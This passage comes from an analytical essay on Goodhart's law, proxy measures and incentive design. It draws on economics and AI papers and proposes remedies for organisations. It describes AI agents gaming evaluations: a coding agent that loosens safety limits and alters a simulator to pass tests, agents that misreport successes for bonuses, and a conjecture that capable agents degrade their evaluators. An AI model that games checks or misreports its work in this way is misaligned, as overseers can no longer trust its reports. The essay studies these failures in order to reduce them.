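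This is a weak basis for Manheim's premise. The rule can ignore any differences that do not affect the right action, so a regulator does not need to distinguish ten kinds of cold weather if all of them require heating. johnswentworth (2023), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the paper's claim "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning of working out a system's structure from information about it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that research on artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, although they defend a similar idea in a different form.

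A system can also have low entropy and still fail. The discussion of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (about 177°C). It counts as a good regulator because the temperature hardly varies.

More seriously for Manheim, the theorem assumes that the probabilities of events in the system stay constant or change only slowly. Employees respond to a bonus scheme in a way that the weather does not respond to a heater, so this assumption excludes the reaction that Goodhart's law is about. The theorem also does not indicate how badly an imperfect regulator will perform.

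One remark by Conant and Ashby supports a residual loss. They point out that a regulator that reacts to changes in the thing it controls can never remove all variation in it. An ordinary thermostat, for example, turns the heating on only after the room has got colder. An organisation that corrects its measures only after seeing bad results is in a similar position, though the remaining error may be small.

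Without the theorem, Manheim's argument still has some force, but a simplification does harm only if people can exploit what it leaves out and have a reason to. Safelite's count of windscreens left out quality, yet installers gained little from careless work because they had to redo it unpaid. Manheim himself accepts that simple metrics can regulate simple products and systems, that the parties can negotiate their way to cooperation if someone can model all their needs and goals, and that a strong enough sense of mission may align people without any metrics. His argument still gives good reason to expect some loss to remain in most large organisations. By Holmström's theorem on teams, a loss can remain even with a perfect measure if the team has to share out exactly what it produces, though neither argument implies that measures backfire.

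### What happens to qualities outside the measure

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a more definite conclusion using a formal model of AI systems, but the mathematics does not depend on the agent being a machine.

The state of the world is a list of attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and the principal's utility U(s) increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, where C also increases with each attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The principal cannot describe everything it values, so it gives the agent a proxy that increases with some attributes and does not depend on the rest. The agent then changes the world step by step until the proxy cannot increase any further.

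If this process settles at some state, every attribute outside the proxy has fallen to its minimum. To see why, suppose an ignored attribute were still above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, none of which can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If the agent's proxy is revenue plus engagement and it raises the two together,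 utility climbs to 20, at which point all four are at 5. After that, each gain in revenue and engagement is smaller than the loss it causes in diversity and well-being. The process ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the others at zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the proxy rose at every step.

Even in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an attribute can be at its minimum without a loss of utility, as they acknowledge. The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Each unit of resources does twice as much good when spent on y as on x, so spending everything on y maximises both the proxy and utility.

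### Whether the harm has a limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the agent will end below any given utility level, however low, if an ignored attribute can fall far enough and a condition called compactness holds. Roughly, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads either to a state that resources do not allow or to arbitrarily low utility.

Another of Neth's examples shows how much depends on that proviso. Suppose the world has two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. Utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone because nobody can measure beauty. Utility is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. An agent that maximises x will push y down to its minimum, and the resulting utility depends on what that minimum is.

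| Lowest possible y | Final x | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

The harm is unlimited across the series of problems, because one can always choose a problem with a lower minimum. Within any single problem it is limited, since y can fall only as far as that problem allows. A school that cares only about test scores, for example, can cut the time for class discussion to zero but no further, whatever that does to its pupils. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) made a similar point, that an optimal agent will, roughly speaking, perform arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad area of the space. The theorem does not establish whether such an area exists in the real world.

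Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail. In one respect it is too weak, because it can hold where the agent does no harm. In the first row of the table, where y cannot fall below zero, compactness holds whether the world starts at (3, 3) or (2, 2). Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 in the first case but rises from 4 to 4.25 in the second.

In another respect compactness is too strong. It rules out any utility function that cannot fall below some limit, yet maximising a measure can make things worse even with such a function. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1, so compactness fails. An agent that starts at (3, 3) and maximises x still moves the world to the same worse state, and utility falls from 0.998 to 0.986.

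### Neth's two balance conditions

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions, one corresponding closely to a residual loss and the other to backfiring. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest possible utility, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum. The agent drives all ignored features to their minimum, so under this condition it cannot end in any of those states, and some loss remains.

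*Actual Balance* is a stronger condition. It holds if some ignored feature is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. Maximising the proxy then always leads to a worse result than doing nothing. In the example, the best state without any beauty has a utility of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where utility is 4.

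The damage in the same example can be measured in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best possible utility minus the utility that the proxy leads to, which here is 6.64 − 4.25, or 2.40 when calculated before rounding. *Actual proxy loss* is the starting utility minus the utility that the proxy leads to. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2). Even if an organisation could remove the misalignment entirely, by finding out and pursuing what it really values, this would be worthwhile only if it used up less utility than the ideal proxy loss. An organisation that had to give up 3 units of utility to measure beauty would do better to keep its imperfect measure.

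Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement would give something to at least one person who has no representative. For Actual Balance, he argues that the present state of the world is usually at least somewhat well-rounded. For instance, a university department's papers have some originality now, and publishing more papers, however many, would not make up for losing all of it.

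This is plausible for a department that already does good work, but less so for an organisation that performs badly, which has less to lose. When few English ambulance services were meeting their response target, for example, a crude measure could do a lot of good before the neglect of other work outweighed the benefit.

Both conditions also assume that the agent finishes optimising. The model describes where optimisation ends but not how long it takes. In the example, an agent that starts at (2, 2) and raises x as far as resources allow before changing y would first raise utility to 6, then lower it to 4.25. A principal that stopped the agent before it changed y would have gained a good deal. Neth notes that outside events or a lack of control may also prevent an agent from driving everything else to its minimum, though he thinks it unwise to count on this.

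The proof also requires every ignored attribute to use up resources that the agent could spend on the proxy, which may not be true of real work. If preparing a drill lesson also makes it easier to lead a discussion, the teacher gains nothing on the test by cutting out discussion completely.

### An agent that partly shares the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent cares only about its proxy. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) give the agent some concern for the principal's goal and still find a loss. They present the paper as applying Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model to AI.

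A task has N qualities, of which an evaluator can assess only K. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among them, and each extra unit of effort on a quality improves it by less than the one before. The principal gives quality i a weight of wᵢ. The agent's own weights are

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluator assesses
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluator does not assess

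where rᵢ is the reward for quality i, and λ is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent, somewhere between 0 and 1.

Wang and Huang prove that unassessed qualities receive less effort than in the first best, provided every quality receives some effort in both cases. The agent's weight on each unassessed quality is 1 − λ times the principal's, and its weight on each assessed quality is a higher multiple. Suppose an unassessed quality received at least its first-best effort. The agent balances its efforts so that one more unit is worth the same to it on every quality. The other unassessed qualities would therefore also receive at least their first-best effort, and the assessed qualities, with their higher multiples, would receive more than theirs. Total effort would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

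The teacher again has ten hours, but now the value of each activity is the square root of the hours spent on it, so pupils benefit from either one alone. The principal gives drill and discussion a weight of 1 each, the evaluator gives drill 1 and discussion 0, and λ is ½. The teacher's weights are then 1 for drill and ½ for discussion, so the teacher spends eight hours on drill and two on discussion. The total value is √8 + √2 ≈ 4.24, compared with 2√5 ≈ 4.47 for an even split, a loss of only about 5 per cent. Even a teacher who cared only about the evaluation would achieve 3.16, about 71 per cent of the first best.

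The proof of a residual loss therefore assumes that λ is above zero. If the agent fully adopted the principal's goal, λ and the loss would both be zero. Wang and Huang argue that denying their assumption would amount to denying that training can influence an agent at all. But an agent could respond to evaluation during training and afterwards behave the same way whether or not anyone evaluates it. Whether any training method can achieve this is an empirical question.

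Their model also assumes that an evaluator assesses some qualities and ignores others completely. A single overall score might cover everything, and if it weighted every quality exactly as the principal does, it would give the agent the same weights as the principal and there would be no loss. Wang and Huang reply to this objection that one number gives the agent only one direction in which to improve, but one direction is enough if it matches the principal's goal. In the linear bonus model, too, a single measure achieves the first best if it points the same way as the goal. However, nobody knows how to construct such a score for most complex work. Wang and Huang accept that an evaluation may cover every quality in *formal verification*, where a computer checks a program or a proof against an exact specification.

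They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain more tools. Each tool adds a quality to assess, and so does each pair of tools that an agent might combine wrongly. If every pair matters, 10 tools produce 55 qualities, 20 produce 210 and 100 produce 5,050. An evaluator that can handle five qualities per tool would cover 91 per cent of them with 10 tools, 48 per cent with 20 and 10 per cent with 100. The same arithmetic would apply to a company that adds departments whose work has to fit together.

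The argument so far is sound if evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs. Wang and Huang then conclude that distortion must grow as coverage shrinks, citing their earlier proof. But that proof shows only that some distortion exists whenever the evaluator covers some qualities but not all, and the conclusion is false in general. If the evaluator assesses nothing, all the agent's weights are 1 − λ times the principal's, so the agent divides its effort as the principal would wish and there is no distortion.

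The table shows the loss as a share of the first best for a task with ten equally important qualities, again with square roots and λ = ½. In the middle column, each assessed quality earns a reward of 1. In the last column, a fixed total reward of 10 is divided among the assessed qualities.

| Qualities assessed | Loss with equal rewards | Loss with a fixed total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
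| 1 | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 8 | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

With equal rewards, the loss is largest when the evaluator assesses about a third of the qualities, and it falls again as coverage shrinks further. Wang and Huang's conclusion does hold in the last column, as long as the evaluator assesses something, because the same reward is concentrated on fewer qualities as coverage shrinks. So low coverage is dangerous mainly when the few qualities an evaluator can see carry large rewards. The zero in the first row arises because the agent uses its whole budget whether or not anyone rewards it, which may be realistic for a language model but is less so for an employee.

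Wang and Huang write in their abstract that the severity of the problem grows "without bound", but in their model the agent's work can never be worth less than nothing, so the loss can be at most the entire first-best value. They also conjecture, but say they have not proved, that a sufficiently capable agent would start to degrade the evaluation, so that greater ability could make the principal worse off.

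### How much information a safe proxy needs

A designer might hope to remove the misalignment by describing the goal in more detail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much detail an extremely capable agent would require. The agent in the paper knows its environment completely and chooses the policy that maximises a fixed proxy for the value of outcomes.

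Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best result of a policy chosen without any information. A robot following such a policy will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result when a highly capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward. They expect this result to be much worse, because the agent might rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two baselines. Such a catastrophe is a form of backfiring, since the principal would have done better with a policy that used no information.

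In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. A share q of all outcomes is safe, each outcome is attainable with probability p, and the agent must reach a safe outcome with probability at least v. The proxy then has to contain at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about what the designer values. The expression in square brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome when few are safe. The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. A list of safe outcomes needs about 1/p entries before one of them is likely to be available.

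If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the agent must reach a safe outcome half the time, the term in square brackets is about 4 bits and the total is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is vastly greater. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for an agent that maintains software might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are only illustrative.

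The result also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help to predict the value of any other. In practice, someone who knows that a designer objects to a blackout in one city can guess the designer's opinion of a blackout in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, so that p becomes the chance that the agent can reach a given group. They argue that p would probably remain tiny, but only for the special case where each policy leads to one definite outcome and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If some group were attainable half the time, with the other numbers unchanged, the minimum would drop from 4 million bits to 8 bits. The case for inevitable catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how far values generalise from one situation to another, which the theorem does not establish.

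Marklund and colleagues give the example of an electric utility that rewards a coding agent for keeping outages rare and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The company could easily forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

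The harm in this model is limited because every outcome has a value between −1 and 1. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information about the goal, however small, there is a proxy that improves on the uninformed policy if the agent optimises it only moderately. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and degree of optimisation exist, but not how to find them.

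A proxy that is nearly right can still lead to the loss of almost all the achievable value in some environments. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal through an intermediate step. If reaching the goal is worth 100 but the agent then waits about 1,000 rounds for another chance, the average value is about 0.1 a round. A proxy that is otherwise correct awards 5 points for each round spent at the intermediate step, so the agent stays there and never goes on to the goal. The principal gets none of the value it could have had, although it is no worse off than if it had done nothing. Similarly, a charity that gave its staff a little credit for raising money, as well as for spending it well, might end up only raising money.

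### A pressure that other forces can hold back

John and colleagues see misalignment as less inevitable than these theorems suggest. In their account, rewarding or selecting people by an imperfect proxy creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal, but it does so only if nothing else in the system counterbalances that pressure.

They give three reasons why organisations can rarely do without proxies. First, many goals can't be observed directly. Even if the officials in Hanoi could have counted every rat in the city, a fall in the total would not have told them whom to pay. Second, nobody can foresee all the consequences of an action, so a measure that works today may fail in circumstances its designers did not consider. Third, an organisation that wants to choose consistently between options has to rank them, which in effect reduces many considerations to a single scale. This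 is a better case for imperfect measures than the one Manheim builds on Conant and Ashby, because it rests on ordinary limits of observation and foresight.

The pressure arises only when the proxy has consequences for the agents and they can raise it without serving the goal to the same extent. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to offer more ways to do this, and often easier ones, but they describe this as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

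Several things can keep the pressure from doing much damage. Some proxies are tied so closely to the goal that nobody can fake them. Others stay useful even when they inflate. If every school raises its grades by the same amount, employers can still tell the stronger pupils from the weaker ones. An organisation may also tolerate some extra noise in a measure. John and colleagues argue that the most important limit on divergence is pressure to succeed on the organisation that sets the measure, such as a firm faces when it competes for customers. A bad measure can last a long time and do far more harm in a public institution that faces no comparable threat.

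The claim that organisations are under pressure to drift from their goals is hard to refute if something else may always cancel that pressure, because success and failure are both consistent with it. It can be tested when the stakes change while other things stay roughly the same. In Chicago, the reforms raised suspected cheating in weak classes but not significantly in strong ones. In England, altered records explained only a minor part of the gain in ambulance response times. Both results fit the view that the pressure is real but only partly takes effect. Neither can show whether any organisation has ever eliminated the loss completely, since nobody knows what the outcome would have been without any misalignment.

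This view is also compatible with the theorems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent drives every ignored attribute to its minimum because their basic model leaves out anything that would stop it, such as patients who complain, competitors who offer better service or employees who are ashamed of doing bad work.

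## What reduces the misalignment, and at what cost?

Patients' complaints and employees' shame can limit drift even when no one has planned for this. An organisation can also deliberately change its rewards, its measures, how it judges work or whom it hires. Each of these remedies addresses a different source of misalignment and has its own drawbacks.

### Weaker rewards and separate jobs

The simplest response to a distorted measure is to tie less pay to it or, in the extreme case, to pay a fixed wage. Workers then put in less effort, so the firm may give up gains like Safelite's.

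Firms seem to offer weaker incentives where work is hard to measure. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2004) analysed a 1999 survey answered by 326 American car dealerships. Service managers are responsible for things like repair quality, which are harder to measure than sales. Their main bonuses were an estimated $13,700 smaller than those of sales managers, after allowing for experience, number of staff and several other differences. However, bonus size is only a rough guide to incentive strength, since a bad year also makes bonuses smaller.

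A principal can also cap the reward by paying a bonus for reaching a standard and nothing more for exceeding it. Manheim expects salespeople with a capped bonus to be less likely to steal credit from colleagues or alienate customers. That depends on whether they can reach the standard honestly, which many Wells Fargo branches could not. A limit can also become a target. After regulators limited flight crews' duty hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, so some crews may now work longer than before.

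Another option is to put measurable and unmeasurable work into different jobs, so that a strong reward for one doesn't draw effort away from the other. Holmström and Milgrom modelled two identical workers dividing many small tasks and found that each task should have only one person responsible for it. If the workers share two tasks and each earns a bonus on both, each is exposed to the luck in both measures. If each instead takes over one task completely at the same bonus rate, they work as hard as before but bear half as much risk in total. Neither can free-ride on the other, so this part of the work also doesn't need an outside owner to withhold pay.

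They also found that the noisiest tasks should go to the worker with the lower bonus rate, because the cost of risk is proportional to the square of the rate times the variance of the measure. With rates of 1 and 2 and variances of 4 and 1, giving the noisy task to the worker on the lower rate costs 1² × 4 + 2² × 1 = 8, while the reverse costs 2² × 4 + 1² × 1 = 17. The best arrangement therefore has one job with hard-to-measure tasks and weak incentives, and another with easy-to-measure tasks, strong incentives and more work.

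Many jobs can't be divided this way. The worker who decides how fast to fit a part also decides how carefully to fit it, and Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates how freely a firm can group tasks. A firm that can't separate tasks can instead restrict what else the agent does. An employer has more reason to forbid personal errands for an official on a fixed wage than for a salesperson on commission, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to return to work. On this view, the rigid rules that Merton saw as a source of drift are partly a sensible response to poor measurement.

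### Several measures

Additional measures can correct a distortion directly. Manheim points out that if a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science, art and physical education don't count towards it. Even a crude measure, such as hours of art lessons, would reduce the pressure to abolish them.

A second measure helps less if the same trick inflates both measures. In the earlier example, a unit of quantity is worth 3 to the firm and a unit of quality is worth 4. Suppose the firm can now measure both, but staff can manipulate either measure, and a unit of manipulation takes them as much effort as a unit of real work. The best bonus on quality alone then achieves 32 per cent of the first-best gain. Adding a bonus on quantity raises this to 50 per cent if each measure takes a different trick to manipulate, but only to 35 per cent if staff can earn both bonuses with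 the same trick. Manheim's example is a school that tests more subjects to get a fuller picture of learning. The extra tests do nothing to stop cheating, and they take more time away from teaching.

Several checks can also make false claims harder to get away with. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, models an AI agent that reports its own successes and earns a bonus for them. If check k catches a false claim with probability sₖ, and the K checks are independent, a false claim escapes them all with probability

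(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_K)

If three checks each catch half of all false claims, one false claim in eight (½ × ½ × ½) gets through. Su concludes that at most one claim in eight can be both false and profitable if agents gain nothing from false claims that are caught.

This limit applies to all the claims an agent makes, not to those that pass. If 80 out of 100 claims are false, about 10 of them pass along with the 20 true ones, so about a third of the accepted claims are false. The checks work better when they deter false claims. If the penalty for being caught equals the bonus for success, a false claim loses the agent three-quarters of a bonus on average, so a calculating agent would not make one.

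This result depends on the checks being independent. If all three miss the same false claims, half of those claims escape, as with one check. If the checks behave like a single check half the time and independently the other half, 5/16 of false claims escape, the average of 1/2 and 1/8. Three reviewers who read the same misleading report are likely to make the same mistake, and so are three copies of one AI model. Su adds that independence can fail when the agent influences which check it faces.

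Su's experiments are a weak test of the bound. In a simulation, replacing a review based on several measures with one based on success alone raised the share of false claims only from 11.5 to 11.7 per cent. But the extra measures, such as speed and cost, would not expose a false claim. Removing verification raised the share to 13.7 per cent. It also saved resources, so the system produced 14 per cent more value per unit of resources. But net value fell by 8.7 per cent once Su counted the bonuses as a cost. Su also ran 240 trials with real language models on short tasks, but false claims made up at most 1.7 per cent of results in any group, which left almost no gaming for extra checks to reduce.

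### Measures that staff cannot predict

People cannot easily game a formula they do not know, so an organisation can keep its measure secret, choose it at random, or settle part of it after the work is done. These methods address only gaming that relies on knowing the formula, so a noisy measure will still reward luck even if nobody games it.

Manheim notes that a secret measure works only if staff understand the goal without it, because otherwise the rewards will seem arbitrary. Staff also gradually work out the measure by seeing who gets rewarded, and managers whose own results depend on it may leak it. Secrecy therefore works best for a measure that the organisation uses once and then replaces, like an exam paper.

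Choosing the measures after the work is done lets the organisation discard any that people have gamed. Staff who know in advance that this may happen have less reason to game any of them. But the rewards come later, and whoever chooses can favour friends. Manheim suggests setting only part of the scheme afterwards, such as the weights, and leaving the decision to someone not directly involved. A lottery with rules announced beforehand would remove the discretion, though staff may think it unfair for chance to affect their pay.

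*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) shows when the benefits of such uncertainty outweigh its drawbacks. It considers an agent who has two tasks and privately knows which is easier. Suppose some teachers find discussion harder than drill and others find drill harder. To get a teacher to do both, the school must pay more for the one that teacher finds harder, so it needs two contracts. If it can't tell the teachers apart and offers both contracts, at least some teachers will choose the one that pays extra for what they already find easy, and then do only that. The paper proves that no menu of transparent linear contracts can avoid this.

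Now suppose the school tosses a coin after the work is done to decide whether to pay £10 an hour for drill or for discussion. A teacher who spends all ten hours on drill gets either £100 or nothing, while one who spends five hours on each gets £50 for certain. The average pay is the same, so a teacher who dislikes risk has a reason to do both, even if one is somewhat harder.

A teacher who does not split their time exactly evenly still bears some risk from the coin toss, and the school has to compensate them for it. For any such scheme, some transparent contract produces the same total effort with less risk. The coin toss can therefore be worthwhile only if the school values balance highly, does not know which activity each teacher finds easier, and has teachers who dislike risk enough to respond. It works best when teachers only slightly prefer one activity to the other, and it also works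 well when they strongly dislike risk and the measures contain little noise.

The argument has limits even in theory. Ederer and colleagues compare only schemes in which pay is linear once the coin has landed. They acknowledge a more complicated transparent contract could do as well for less money, but argue that it would be hard to describe and understand. The coin toss also loses its effect if more effort raises only the chance of succeeding at a task, not the amount achieved.

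Their examples from practice show that people want opacity more clearly than they show that it works. After U.S. News published its formula for ranking law schools, some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates. U.S. News then signalled that it would reveal less about its methods. Bevan and Hood also proposed assessing English hospitals in a more random way.

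### Judgement in place of formulas

A supervisor can notice things nobody thought to include in a formula, such as a sale that the customer will soon regret. Judgement therefore addresses both distortion and gaming that is discovered only later. Manheim gives the example of programmers who rate one another's work. Counting finished features rewards fast, sloppy code, but colleagues who have to maintain that code will probably rate it poorly.

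The car dealerships seem to have used judgement in this way. About a fifth to a quarter of managers received a discretionary bonus, which the dealership set without a formula. This bonus tended to be smaller when a manager's main bonus was large and depended on an easily manipulated measure. Gibbs and colleagues think the dealerships were taking back rewards that managers might have gained by manipulation. Managers also said that missing an easily manipulated target was more likely to damage their promotion prospects, perhaps because failing on such a measure suggests very poor work. The survey showed no clear sign that dealerships used discretionary bonuses to correct for luck.

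The main drawback of relying on supervisors' judgement is favouritism. Staff can win a supervisor's good opinion by flattery or looking busy, and if they compete for a fixed pot of money, they have reason to criticise their colleagues. Rating staff also takes time from other work. At the dealerships, managers who had held their posts longer were more likely to receive a discretionary bonus. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that judgement works better once people trust each other, but the same pattern would appear if owners favoured people they had known for years.

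Judgement also fails when the person judging gains from getting it wrong. In Benson's study, for example, sales managers kept poor performers to meet their own quotas.

### Mission and hiring

An organisation can also try to reduce the conflict of interests itself. In *Bureaucracy*, James Q. Wilson described an agency as having a sense of mission when its managers and staff widely share and endorse a view of its central tasks. Such an agency can rely less on other incentives, which helps most where managers can observe neither the work nor its results. But Wilson warned that staff give less energy to tasks outside this shared view.

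Some evidence suggests that motivation can replace measurement. Manheim cites research by Imran Rasul and colleagues, who found that giving civil servants autonomy worked better than managing them through extensive measurement and accountability. The results of an experiment by the economist Lea Cassar fitted the prediction that a mission can replace some monetary incentives.

Economists who study organisational missions have mostly concluded that an organisation should hire people who share its goals. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) argues that it should sometimes hire people whose preferences differ from its own, because the difference can offset a bias in its measures.

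Suppose a board wants a manager to spend about half of a budget on profitable projects and half on environmental ones, and to adjust the split if the manager learns that one kind is unusually productive. The board cannot see what the manager learns, so it pays a bonus based on measured results of both kinds. Measured results correlate with actual results at 0.9 for profit and 0.3 for the environment. The board therefore ties the bonus more strongly to profit, and even a manager who prefers an equal split spends an average of 60 per cent of the budget on profitable projects.

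If all the results vary equally, with a standard deviation of 1, the manager the board should hire would, without any bonus, spend a share on profit of

α = a* + (ρ₂ − ρ₁) / (3c + k)

Here a* is the share the board prefers, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations for profit and the environment. The costs of departing from the preferred split are c for the manager and k for the firm. With both costs equal to 1, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.6/4 = 0.35, so the board should hire someone who would choose to spend only 35 per cent on profit. The bonuses then bring the average back to 50 per cent, and the board can raise the bonus rate on profit from 0.35 to 0.375. The joint surplus rises only from 1.195 to 1.2025, or by less than 1 per cent.

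A manager who shares the board's preferences is the better choice if the manager has no relevant private information, or if the measures are perfect or useless. The board must also be able to tell what candidates really prefer. Chaigneau and Sahuguet warn that a hospital that pays for short-term results may attract doctors who already favour that kind of work. Better measurement can turn a useful bias into a harmful one, because the manager's preferences stay the same when the measure improves.

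Chaigneau and Sahuguet think their model can explain why companies that promise to pursue environmental and social goals often tie little of their chief executive's pay to them. In the model, weak incentives make sense if the company has hired a chief executive who cares about those goals. A critic they cite calls the practice "window dressing". A company that made the promise insincerely would also offer weak incentives, so one cannot tell from the pay pattern alone which explanation is right.

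### Changing the measure, or stopping

When a measure stops working, the organisation can replace it, or keep it for information and stop rewarding it. Ending the reward matters most where Neth's Actual Balance condition holds, because fully optimising the measure then leaves the organisation further from its goal than when it started, even if the early steps help.

To know when to stop, the organisation, like researchers on gaming, needs a separate measure of the goal before the harm becomes hard to reverse. It also needs a figure from before the scheme began for comparison. It may not be able to reward the goal directly, because evidence that is too sparse to set anyone's pay can still show whether a whole scheme is working. Suppose the literacy charity gives a random sample of 400 former learners a reading test, and half of them pass. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which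 is small enough to spot a serious decline. With 25 learners from one branch, it is about 20 points, which is too large to set a fair bonus.

Su recommends two such sources for AI agents: a random sample of claims that a stronger checker examines, and a set of tasks whose results the principal verifies but never uses to set the agent's reward. A gap between the results on these tasks and those on rewarded tasks is a warning sign. For a sales team, Manheim suggests watching repeat sales and customer satisfaction, which should fall if the selling becomes too aggressive.

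An organisation can find some of a measure's faults before launching it by asking people how they would game it. But closing every loophole leaves people less room to use their judgement. Suppose a school counts teachers' classroom hours, which discourages lesson planning. If the school then adds rules on planning, teachers lose the freedom to choose what would help their own pupils most.

A new measure can reduce gaming for a while because it is unfamiliar, but its faults are also harder to foresee, and results from before and after the change are difficult to compare. Removing the reward tied to a measure may also be temporary. British schools introduced a phonics check to find six-year-olds at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. Evidence also does not help if leaders will not act on it, as with Wells Fargo's unpublished count of active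 accounts.

### What car dealerships chose

Dealerships in the 1999 survey rarely relied on one remedy. Managers could earn up to three formula bonuses, and the first was nearly always the largest. It averaged about $131,000 among general managers who received it. General managers and department managers rated the measure behind each bonus from 1 to 5 on several properties.

| Property of the measure (average rating) | Main bonus | Second bonus | Third bonus |
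|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects factors outside the manager's control | 2.72 | 2.98 | 3.12 |
| Reflects overall performance | 3.63 | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Encourages cooperation | 3.73 | 3.58 | 3.47 |
| Causes a short-term focus | 3.35 | 3.31 | 2.94 |
| Motivates manipulation | 2.55 | 2.55 | 2.37 |

The main measure, usually some form of profit, was better than the others on the first three properties but no better on the last two. Dealerships apparently chose it because managers could control it and it reflected much of their work. They paid larger main bonuses where the measure encouraged cooperation, but how easily it could be manipulated made no significant difference to the size of the bonus.

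The firms seem to have dealt with manipulation in other ways. Second and third bonuses were larger when their measures encouraged cooperation more than the main bonus's measure did, and when their measures were harder to manipulate. Almost a quarter of these bonuses included a lump sum, compared with 2 per cent of main bonuses. A lump sum can get employees to do a minimum of the work they would otherwise neglect, without rewarding them for doing more and more of it. Discretionary bonuses and promotion were a further correction.

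The ratings are the managers' own opinions, and a large bonus may make its recipient more aware of the temptation to manipulate the measure. The survey also did not test whether dealerships that combined several remedies performed better. Still, it suggests that a firm can keep a strong incentive on an imperfect measure if it has other ways to correct for the measure's faults.

### Which remedy suits which condition

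The table draws on the theory and evidence for each remedy, but few rows are based on a direct test in organisations. An organisation may meet several of the conditions at once.

| Condition | Remedy | Main cost | Likely to fail when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff do valuable unmeasured work willingly | Weaker rewards | Less effort on measured work | Little happens without a reward |
| Measurable and unmeasurable tasks can be separated | Separate jobs | Less flexibility | One person controls both speed and quality |
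| The main measure omits something that can be measured | More measures | Time and complexity | One trick inflates them all |
| Staff make claims that others can verify | Independent checks | Cost of checking | The checks share a blind spot |
| Staff know the goal but exploit the formula | Secret, random or later-chosen measures | Risk and a sense of unfairness | Staff work out the formula, or do not understand the goal |
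| A supervisor sees more than the figures show | Judgement | Favouritism | The supervisor gains from a wrong verdict |
| Nobody can measure important work well | Mission and selective hiring | Neglect of tasks outside the mission | Candidates can hide their preferences |
| Independent evidence about the goal arrives in time | Changing or dropping the measure | Loss of comparable figures | Leaders ignore the evidence |

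Child protection remains among the hardest cases because managers cannot easily separate the measurable part of the work from the rest, and extra indicators are likely to miss the same things as the existing ones. Managers must therefore rely on weak incentives, careful hiring and the judgement of experienced colleagues, and review a random sample of cases in detail to check whether these are working.
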